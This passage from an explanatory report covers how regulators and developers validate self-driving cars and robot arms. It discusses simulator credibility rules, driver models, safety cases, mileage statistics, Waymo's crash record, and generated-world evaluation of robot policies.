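In the concrete scenario above, the automated car closes at 30 km/h on a car ten metres ahead, which gives a TTC of 1.2 seconds. The rule requires a robotaxi with belted passengers to avoid this collision, but not a shuttle bus with standing passengers. It applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Because regulators fixed these numbers in advance, a manufacturer can't decide after a collision that it was unavoidable.

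Under simpler criteria, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hid the pedestrian, the vehicle must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. In a test for needless braking, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole lid or a small branch. Without such a test, a policy could do well on the collision criteria by stopping for everything.

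The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show that, compared with human drivers, its vehicle does not raise the risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. A manufacturer therefore cannot use fewer motorway collisions to offset more collisions with pedestrians. But manufacturers cannot get the human baseline by testing real drivers, because that would mean putting them through thousands of near-crashes.

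Engineers therefore use computer models of a driver. Waymo's established model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses it as the benchmark for Waymo's car in reconstructions of fatal collisions. The paper distinguishes keeping out of a conflict from avoiding the collision once a conflict has begun, and it examines the second.

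In June 2026, Waymo and researchers at the Dutch university TU Delft published a new driver model in *Nature Communications*. NIEON focuses on when a person would react to a threat, while the new model, which Waymo (2026) calls the Reference Driver, or ReD, also predicts what the person would do. It is based on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. The simulated driver holds beliefs about what other road users intend, updates them as the situation develops, and chooses to brake, swerve, or do both. IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* reports that the model predicts human responses to dangerous situations with high accuracy, and that no earlier model had combined the different ways of avoiding a collision.

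ReD can reveal a weakness that the EU's cut-in rule does not. The rule takes effect when the other car is already 30 cm into the lane. A careful driver would often have noticed it drifting towards the line and eased off earlier, and according to Waymo, ReD can represent this kind of anticipation. A policy that waits for the intrusion and then brakes as hard as it can would pass the EU rule every time but compare poorly with ReD. Waymo also says the model needs no hand-written rules or human annotation, so engineers could apply it to thousands of scenarios.

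There are two reasons for caution. Waymo helped create the benchmark it uses to assess its own cars, though it has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can test it. Also, judging a car against a human benchmark means excusing any collision that the modelled person would also have had. An automated car with lidar may detect a pedestrian in the dark long before a person could, and a regulator might reasonably expect it to use that ability.

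ReD could also help with the problem of traffic that doesn't react. Waymo says its method extends to how road users interact, so a version of it might drive the other cars in a simulator. It would need adjusting first, because real traffic includes careless drivers and the Reference Driver is careful by design.

### Showing that the simulator is credible

The regulation calls the last part of the process a *credibility assessment*. The manufacturer writes a "simulation handbook" that explains what the simulator is for, how it works, how accurate it is and who uses it. The authority examines the handbook and may run its own physical tests. The result is an envelope, a stated range of uses in which simulated results count as evidence. For example, a simulator may be credible for cut-ins on dry roads but not for pedestrians in fog.

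**Scope.** The manufacturer has to state the simulator's assumptions, its known limits and the range of parameters it can handle. This is easier for a conventional simulator, because engineers can list the road surfaces and sensors they have modelled. A network will generate something for any prompt, including conditions that were rare in its training data, and nothing in the output shows when that data was insufficient. The developer therefore has to find the network's limits through testing. A published breakdown of the training data, such as ZYT's, would be a useful start. The developer should either test the rare conditions carefully or exclude them from the simulator's stated scope.

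Engineers normally check a simulator by changing one parameter at a time, such as tyre grip, to see which ones affect the result most. The regulation requires this *sensitivity analysis* and requires the manufacturer to describe the uncertainty in the critical parameters. It defines a parameter as a value that engineers cannot observe directly and have to infer from data. The learned numbers inside a neural network fit this definition well, but a large model has billions of them and none corresponds to tyre grip. A developer could still vary the network's inputs, such as the position of the other car, the weather or the wording of the prompt. If the policy's result changes when the prompt says "overcast" instead of "cloudy", the simulator is too sensitive to wording.

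**Validation against reality.** Engineers run matching scenarios on a track and in the simulator, then compare quantities such as positions, speeds, detection rates and the moment when braking begins. They must choose these measures and justify the tolerated error for the purpose of each test, because a general tolerance can miss errors that change the result. In the cut-in, the simulated car has a closing speed of 30 km/h. It uses 2.1 metres of the 10-metre gap before the brakes reach full effect and another 5.8 metres while braking at 6 m/s², which leaves 2.1 metres to spare. If the real road allows braking of only 4 m/s², the car needs 10.8 metres and hits the other vehicle at roughly 9 km/h. The simulator would then record a pass for a scenario that ends in a collision on the real road, and no viewer could see the error in grip in the video.

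The timing of the simulator matters just as much. With OmniDreams's 533-millisecond blocks, the policy may detect half a second late that the other car has crossed the line. By then the gap has shrunk by up to 4.4 metres, more than twice the margin, so a good policy could fail the test because of the delay. OmniDreams may still suit slower events, but in this setup it cannot support a claim about a close cut-in, regardless of image quality.

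The regulation lets engineers validate a simulator's sensors, surroundings and vehicle separately. This favours hybrids such as AlpaSim, because engineers can compare its vehicle physics with a real car on a track and its network's images with real camera recordings. In a pure video model, one network does everything, so engineers can only compare its combined output with reality.

**Random variation.** A video network usually starts from random noise, so the same scene and the same actions can lead to different videos. The regulation allows simulators with a random element if the manufacturer measures how much the results vary and can repeat a run exactly. A developer can normally make runs repeatable by storing the *seed*, the number that determines the random noise, and by keeping the software and hardware the same. To measure the variation, it could run the cut-in with a hundred seeds.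 If the policy avoids a collision in 97 of them, the engineers can replay the other three to find out whether the policy braked late or the network drew the other car in the wrong place. But a hundred runs without a collision would not prove that the network is accurate, because it might make every car look a metre further away than it is, whatever the seed.

To bound a simulator's error, the manufacturer has to identify the sources of uncertainty, calculate their combined effect on the result, and add a safety margin if that effect is large. Engineers can enter the lowest and highest plausible values for grip in a physics simulator and see how the stopping distance changes, but they can't do this with a network that has no value for grip. Comparing the results of different modelling approaches, which the regulation also suggests, would work better for such a network. NVIDIA did much the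 same with OmniDreams and NuRec. The difference between two simulators gives a rough idea of the error in each, unless both learned from the same recordings and share the same faults. Collecting the errors from many matched real and simulated runs and basing the margin on their spread is more dependable.

Change control requires the manufacturer to keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence, describe what changed between versions, and be able to trace each result to its version. In a conventional simulator, an engineer who corrects the lidar model can usually show that the simulated brakes work as before. Retraining a network changes millions or billions of parameters, so an update meant to improve how it renders snow may also change how it renders brake lights. The regulation lets manufacturers carry over results from earlier assessments, but there is little basis for doing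 so with a retrained network. This is an obstacle for systems such as *World-VLA-Loop*, which correct the world model after every round of policy training. A developer can freeze one version for testing. If the developer also stores the real track recordings and keeps them out of the training data, it can repeat the comparison for each new version without returning to the track.

A manufacturer that relies on another organisation's product has to explain why it trusts that product's quality. Developers who start from someone else's general-purpose model, as Waymo did with Genie 3, would have to explain why they trust a network whose training data they may never have seen.

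None of these rules excludes a neural network in principle. A hybrid simulator might well pass if it were frozen in one version and validated on the track for a narrow class of scenarios. The rules do exclude the broad claim that a generated world is realistic and that any policy that does well in it is therefore safe. Under the regulation, even a fully credible simulator cannot replace the required physical tests, but engineers may use it for scenarios that are difficult to stage. For instance, they could drive 20 of the 10,000 cut-ins on a track, check the simulator against those results, and run the rest in simulation.

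Much depends on how thoroughly the authority checks the manufacturer's documents. It spot-checks them, and the regulation forbids it to replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with its own. An authority without specialists in generative models would struggle to challenge a handbook of several hundred pages.

### The safety case

Regulators increasingly ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. They do not expect simulation alone to establish safety. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts the safety case with a rule that prescribes a single performance figure.

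The argument's main claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its ODD, and narrower claims support it. One of these might be that the vehicle handles cut-ins at least as well as a careful driver. The evidence for it would be track tests, simulated runs, the handbook that shows the simulator is credible, and crash data that show the ranges are realistic. If a reviewer finds that the simulator models grip incorrectly, the simulated runs no longer support that claim. Everyone can then see which claims have lost support, which isn't possible with a test report that gives only an overall pass rate.

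Waymo applies the same idea to every new version of its software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò et al., 2025) explains how a developer can decide whether a release is ready. Reviewers assess the remaining risk against several criteria, and a good result on one doesn't make up for a bad result on another. Here too the developer judges its own product. A safety case lets others inspect the reasoning, but the manufacturer chooses which evidence to present, and a reviewer may accept a neat argument that omits an important hazard.

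Several standards help engineers build such a case. ISO 34502 describes a scenario-based method for evaluating automated driving, including how to derive scenarios and how to decide which collisions are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a working camera mistaking a white lorry for the sky. Its goal is to reduce both known dangerous scenarios and undiscovered ones. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, without prescribing specific tests or pass marks.

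Critics usually object that scenario libraries contain only what somebody recorded or imagined. Engineers can search the ranges automatically for combinations that make a policy fail, and they can measure how much of real traffic a library represents, but neither method will find a type of event that is missing altogether. To address this, the EU regulation requires manufacturers to report within a month if they have to modify a system because of a newly discovered and significant danger, and to describe any scenario they had not anticipated. The library therefore grows after approval, partly through events that have already put people at risk.

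### Where the rules stand in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, adopted rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation of such systems. The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type-approval. A separate Global Technical Regulation is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, which then decide whether to adopt it into their own law. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reported at the time that the regulation would enter into force in about a month and that automated vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

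Both texts treat virtual testing much as the EU does. Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). A late amendment to the global text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

The UN rules set fewer fixed tests than the EU regulation. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Developers can more easily present results from a generated world because no clause ties the evidence to one technique. The rules also leave more to each authority's judgment, so two authorities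 might assess the same world model differently.

The UN group has been writing a guidance document to reduce such differences, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists a refined version for the group's September 2026 session. Some hard questions are still on the agenda for a later meeting, also on GlobalAutoRegs, including the assessment of competent and careful drivers and *end-to-end systems*, in which one network goes from sensor data to driving decisions. Many policies trained in generated worlds work this way. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

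The EU changed its regulation in March 2026 but left the credibility rules unchanged. Until then, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares the removal of this cap for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space at up to 30 km/h. The pass criterion is stricter there than on the road, because the car must avoid every collision with anything that crosses or blocks its path ahead. Car parks are a sensible place to begin because speeds are low and a list of scenarios can come closer to being complete. In November 2026, three committees of the European Parliament also backed mutual recognition of national authorisations for automated vehicles, with common minimum requirements. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back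 draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* reported that the full Parliament was expected to vote on its negotiating position in December.

The global text has no direct effect in the United States. The road safety agency NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026, including on possible conflicts with existing American safety standards. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, but can decline if it gives its reasons. China's representative told the UN group in January that her country was basing a national regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions.

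Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses the careful and competent human driver as its safety standard. Only formally authorised vehicles may be marketed there as self-driving, according to the regulatory news service IGARR. The choice of driver model therefore matters in Britain too, because "careful and competent" has no numerical meaning until someone turns it into a model or a limit such as the EU's 0.94 seconds.

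### What robot standards offer instead

A robot arm in a factory or a kitchen has no equivalent of these scenario rules. Under ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, the company that installs a robot assesses the risks of the whole workplace, including the tool on the arm and the objects it handles, and then adds protection that works whatever the policy does. A fence or a light barrier can stop the arm when someone approaches. Where people and robots share a space, engineers limit the arm's speed and the force with which it can touch a person, and the 2025 revision of the standard incorporated detailed limits for different parts of the body. ISO 13482 covers service robots that work close to people.

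Limiting a robot's speed and force has a major advantage over testing its policy, because a force limit protects a hand even from a failure that no one foresaw. Cars have no equivalent, because hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h is dangerous however gently the policy drives. But limits on speed and force mainly address injuries from the robot's own movement. The robot that Choromanski and colleagues tested could have stayed within every such limit when it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, and so could a robot that put a plastic bowl on a hot stove.

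For mistakes of this kind, engineers could borrow the scenario method. "A person's hand comes near the block that the robot is about to grasp" is a functional scenario. A logical version might place the hand 2 to 30 cm from the block and have it move at up to 1 m/s, and a concrete one might use 5 cm and 0.5 m/s. The pass criterion could require the gripper to stop before it touches the hand. A video world model might be able to test that if matched trials on a real arm showed that it gets the distances right. It computes no forces, so it could not test a criterion that allows contact below a certain force. Engineers would need a real arm and an artificial hand with a pressure sensor to test that.

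## The case for evidence from real operation

Because someone has to decide what goes into a scenario library or a simulator, some safety researchers conclude that only outcomes in real use can finally validate a driving policy. Nidhi Kalra, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, wrote in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that regulators would first have to estimate safety in other ways, but that "widespread deployment will be the true test." Much of the technical argument comes from Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. He does not go as far as Kalra, because he doubts that road miles alone are enough either.

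In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) described simulation as "Highly scalable; less expensive" but warned that it "Only tests things you have thought of!" Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, add that simulation reduces the risk to the public and lets engineers practise known rare events without waiting for them to happen by chance.

### Shared blind spots

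Driving on real roads tests whether the policy can handle what it encounters and also exposes it to whatever the world contains, as Koopman explains in *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020). Simulated driving does only the first. Koopman gives the example of a test car whose developers took it to Australia. The car's software estimated the distance to an animal by assuming that the animal's feet were on the ground, which is wrong for a hopping kangaroo. A billion miles in a simulator without kangaroos would not have revealed the fault.

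The problem is worse when the policy and its tests come from the same recordings. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, point out that training data serves as the specification of a learned system, and ask how anyone would know that it is complete. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. A world model trained on the same data would rarely generate such a person, and engineers who took their test scenarios from that data would not think to include one. The policy would pass every test, but agreement between the generated world and the scenario library would not show that it was safe, because both would have the same gap as the policy.

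More varied training videos and expert hazard analysis both reduce this overlap. But a model that can generate a road worker may still do so too rarely, and the experts may not think of one.

Adding the missing events one by one may also achieve little. Suppose a policy cannot handle 10,000 kinds of dangerous event, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles. A fleet that drives 10 million miles will meet only about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. Even if engineers fix all of those perfectly, a dangerous event will still occur about every 11,000 miles. Koopman calls this a *heavy tail*. Nobody knows how heavy the real tail is, so the example shows only that a long list of repaired faults does not prove that few remain.

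### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how much real driving it would take to show that a car is safe. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If deaths occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn).

For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% for a car that is just as dangerous as the human average. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for n gives

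n = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore drive 275 million miles without a death only once in 20 attempts. Kalra and Paddock used a slightly different formula, but it gives the same answer when death rates are this low. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra notes that 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

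The 275 million miles is a minimum, because a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet has to drive until it has had about 96 deaths. The table applies the same formulas to reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event, to show a rate no worse | Miles to measure that rate to within 20% |
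|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |

The injury row slightly underestimates the driving required, because the formula treats every injury as a separate event and one crash can injure several people. Even so, a medium-sized fleet can measure its injury rate within a few years, while no developer can measure its death rate before launch. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release, and that developers need "innovative methods of demonstrating safety and reliability."

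Koopman, Kane and Black also question the formula's assumption that failures are independent. All the cars in a fleet have the same software faults, and a blizzard, a leap second, Halloween costumes or a coordinated cyberattack could trigger the same fault in many cars at once. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles without incident and then have a dozen crashes in one night.

### Waymo's record

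Waymo has the largest public record. According to its safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
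|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The injury figure is based on roughly 180 crashes, enough to measure the rate to within about 15%. The serious-injury figure is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction in serious-injury crashes could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

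These differences depend on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers built it from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, since a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human fleet, while a Waymo car usually hits a vehicle from outside its own fleet. They also raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. That figure is a national estimate and may not suit every city, but without the correction Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

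There is no such margin for deaths. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the record includes at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a September 2025 collision in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road, and died after another car struck him and drove off. The national death rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is the wrong benchmark for city streets. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths and points instead to simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In those simulations, its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

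The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers read the federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. The IIHS president, David Harkey, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers." The study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), warns that reading the reports by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

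Critics also object to the comparison itself. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some say it sets new cars full of expensive sensors against an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and so mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo has a fairly good answer in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found that its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

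Empty cars may also introduce bias, because a crash injures fewer people when nobody is in one of the vehicles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limitations of the IIHS study, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. The airbag figures suggest that the effect is modest, since Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes.

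An average can also hide who bears the remaining risk. Koopman (2024) notes that the San Francisco Fire Department recorded 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them in the Tenderloin, a poor district. Waymo publishes separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, all of which show large reductions, but nothing comparable for people who are poor, disabled or unusually hard to predict. Its comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car's behaviour contributed.

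### What a good record leaves open

Waymo's figures combine every software version since the service began. The company adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate a single version would need more than 16 months without a death to pass Kalra and Paddock's test. A quarter's driving would also be too little to reliably detect a version that doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes. Waymo has had about one such crash per 90 million miles, so the doubled rate would mean about one per quarter instead of one every two quarters.

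Waymo uses its safety case, not the road record, to approve new versions before release. It later uses road results to check the approval process. This is sensible because a good combined record across many versions approved by the same process gives some reason to trust its next approval. That reason is weaker when a new version differs greatly from earlier ones, for instance because the developer has replaced separate software modules with one large network.

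A record from city streets also provides little evidence about safety on freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. In November 2026, when Waymo already had its 271 million miles, California barred its cars from freeways because they had driven into active construction zones (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). Waymo said those incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have appeared in its injury figures even if the figures had covered freeways.

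New cities raise the same difficulty. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, meaning none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about 15% of the time. Austin's record of none in 21 million miles is much stronger evidence, because such a fleet would match it less than 3% of the time. None of the five cities has much snow, so Waymo's current record contains almost no evidence about winter driving in Toronto, where it plans to open in 2028.

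The record reflects the work of remote assistants as well as the policy. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant, such as whether a traffic light is red. Koopman regards current robotaxis as a combination of computer and human driver. Safety then depends on whether the software detects that it needs help, and whether the assistant understands the scene, has time to act and gives the right answer. If a power cut left hundreds of cars needing help at once, there could be too few assistants. Testing only the policy in a generated world therefore leaves out part of the system that produced Waymo's figures.

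### Testing on the public

If only real use can validate a policy, everyone on the road takes part in the test, and most of them never agreed to it. Over 275 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would kill about three people, and a fleet twice as dangerous would kill about six. Supporters of early deployment reply that human drivers would have killed as many over the same distance, and that delay will lead to more deaths if the new cars are safer. Kalra warns that overly strict standards might prevent the deployment that would show whether the cars are safe. But supporters who make the comparison with human drivers are assuming that the cars are at least as safe as people, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

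Staged deployment is the usual approach. According to El Español, when Waymo enters a new city, human drivers first map the streets, then specialists supervise the tests, and a commercial service may follow. Waymo returned to an earlier stage when it withdrew its driverless cars from freeways. It said it was continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel (WFTV, 2026).

A safety driver prevents many crashes but not all. In his 2018 slides, Koopman asks whether anyone could react in time if the car suddenly turned left into oncoming traffic. The crashes that the driver does prevent are outcomes the test is meant to count, so after each intervention engineers have to work out what the car would have done if left alone. Simulation is an obvious way to do that, but then the road-test evidence depends partly on the tool it is supposed to check.

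Once the cars operate without a human driver, a developer can limit the harm by starting with a small fleet in a small area. Injury crashes are common enough to provide an early warning. If the human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers there. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would travel that far in two weeks. The developer can then expand the area or the fleet, but each expansion brings conditions that the earlier miles did not cover.

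Monitoring has to detect more than crashes. Koopman points out in his 2026 essay that aviation did not reach its present level of safety by waiting for planes to crash. Koopman, Kane and Black propose that developers report unusual situations and near misses, and correct the cause before a similar event hurts someone. Koopman also suggests tracking how often the cars encounter something new. If a million miles pass without a surprise, the developer will learn little from further driving, but he stresses that this does not mean all the dangerous events are known.

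Outsiders can judge a staged deployment only if they can calculate its crash rate. IIHS notes that American rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

### Why robot arms have no comparable record

Manipulation robots have no public record comparable to Waymo's. Cars crash on public roads, where police have recorded collisions for decades, and the US crash-reporting order covers automated vehicles. Robot arms mostly work in factories, warehouses and laboratories. Employers there may have to report a serious injury, but not a dropped tray, a crushed parcel or a gripper that passes within a centimetre of someone's hand. Records of these events could reveal a dangerous policy before it injures anyone.

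Even if companies published these events, it would be hard to turn them into a rate. Miles are roughly comparable from one car to another, but a robot that handles kitchen knives for an hour exposes people to very different risks than one that moves cardboard boxes. Robots also lack a human benchmark, because nobody keeps national statistics on how often people drop a glass or shut a laptop on a pair of scissors. The same policy may also run on arms with different grippers, and a grip that is safe with one may break things with another.

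The arithmetic of road miles also applies to hours of operation. World Labs reported an hour of unaided work, which shows with 95% confidence only that the policy fails less than about three times an hour. To show that a robot injures someone less than once in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours without an injury, or roughly a year's work for a thousand robots running eight hours a day. The company would also have to publish the tasks, the software versions and every human intervention, or outsiders could not tell which policy the hours had tested.

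## Do results in a generated world predict real results?

Real operation gives the most trustworthy results, but it is too slow for judging every new version of a policy. Developers could judge those versions in a generated world instead if its results predicted the real ones. Several teams have checked this for robot arms, all in roughly the same way. They run a set of policies on real robots and in the world model, usually starting from matching images, and compare the success rates.

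### Two measures of agreement

Most teams report a *Pearson correlation*, written r. On a graph of predicted against real success rates, with one point for each policy, r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line and about 0 if there is no linear relation. With p for the predicted rate, R for the real rate, and a bar for the average over all policies,

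r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²].

The other common measure is the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which looks only at the order of the policies. For each policy i, engineers find the policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and take the largest real difference among them. MMRV is the average of these largest differences:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j),

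where V(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulated and real results put i and j in different orders, and 0 if they agree. A value of 0 means a perfect ranking. Here is an example with three policies.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

The simulator ranks B above A, although A's real success rate is 0.20 higher. C is last in both rankings. MMRV is therefore (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13. A developer who trusted this simulator would choose B and get a real success rate 20 percentage points lower than A's. The correlation for the same three policies is 0.86, which many readers would take as a good result.

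Neither r nor MMRV detects a constant error. If an engineer subtracts 0.3 from every prediction, the average prediction also falls by 0.3, so every term pᵢ − p̄ stays the same and so does r. MMRV doesn't change either, because the policies keep the same order. Both measures also miss constant overestimates of success, which are the dangerous kind of error. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 85% and 80% of real trials and the simulator predicts 99%, 94% and 89%. Then r is 1 and MMRV is 0, but the simulator predicts one failure in a hundred for the best policy when the real rate is one in ten. To detect this error, a team also has to report the size of the gap between predicted and real success rates.

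### Eight policies in Veo

The Veo comparison of eight policy versions comes from a larger study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, which included more than 1,600 real trials. All eight are versions of one policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device, which outputs a second of arm movement at a time. The 80 combinations of scene and instruction differed in object positions, clutter, backdrop and wording. Some instructions contained typos, some were in another language, and some were more or less specific than usual.

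Veo's predicted success rates were too low, but they rose and fell with the real ones. The real rates are also estimates. With 80 trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so even real trials may misrank two policy versions that are only a few points apart.

The team then tested whether Veo could predict the effect of a change that the policy had not trained for. An image generator edited the picture from the overhead camera, and a separately trained version of Veo produced matching views for the other three cameras. After running the policy in the edited scene, the team rebuilt the scene on a real table as closely as it could. It made four kinds of change:

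- a red, green or blue cloth as a new background
- a soft toy 3 to 4 inches long as a distraction
- a soft toy 10 to 12 inches long as a distraction
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, such as a toy jeep or a teacup

For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, Veo predicted that soft toys would hurt performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most, and the real robot showed the same pattern. Across the four kinds of change, MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, and the predicted rates were again too low. An MMRV of 0.06 is good but not perfect. If it came from one swapped pair among the four conditions, the real rates for those two differed by about 12 points.

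Developers can use this kind of result to decide what to work on. In many of the simulated failures with unfamiliar objects, the policy reached for a familiar one instead. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for instance, it reached for a banana. The team also compared five versions of the policy under each kind of change. The predictions correlated strongly with real results, especially for backgrounds and distractions. With unfamiliar objects, all five succeeded so rarely that it was hard to tell them apart.

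### Unsafe behaviour in edited scenes

For the safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues wanted scenes whose danger was not obvious from the instruction. A request to pour bleach over a laptop would be useless, because a filter could reject it before the robot moved. A language model checked each proposed scene and kept it only if it contained a hazard, required both the image and the instruction to spot the danger, and left something ambiguous. For example, "Pick up the bottle" qualifies when several bottles are on the table and one is unsafe to handle.

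The real robot repeated two of the simulated robot's mistakes, one with the hand and one with the scissors, which is strong evidence that Veo can reveal real faults. But the team reports examples without saying how many scenes it tried, and it started from scenes in which the simulated robot had already done something dangerous. To find out how often Veo misses a danger, the team would also have to rebuild scenes that the simulated robot handled safely.

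Veo's errors can make a policy look worse or better than it is. An object that appears from nowhere, as in the rollout described earlier, could block the arm and turn a success into a failure, or it could look enough like the target that a failed grasp seems successful. A few such errors matter little when engineers average 80 rollouts to rank policies, but one can invalidate a conclusion drawn from a single video. Every alarming video therefore needs to be checked on a real robot. Choromanski and colleagues expect that more varied recordings of contact between grippers and objects will reduce these errors.

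### Results from a shared leaderboard

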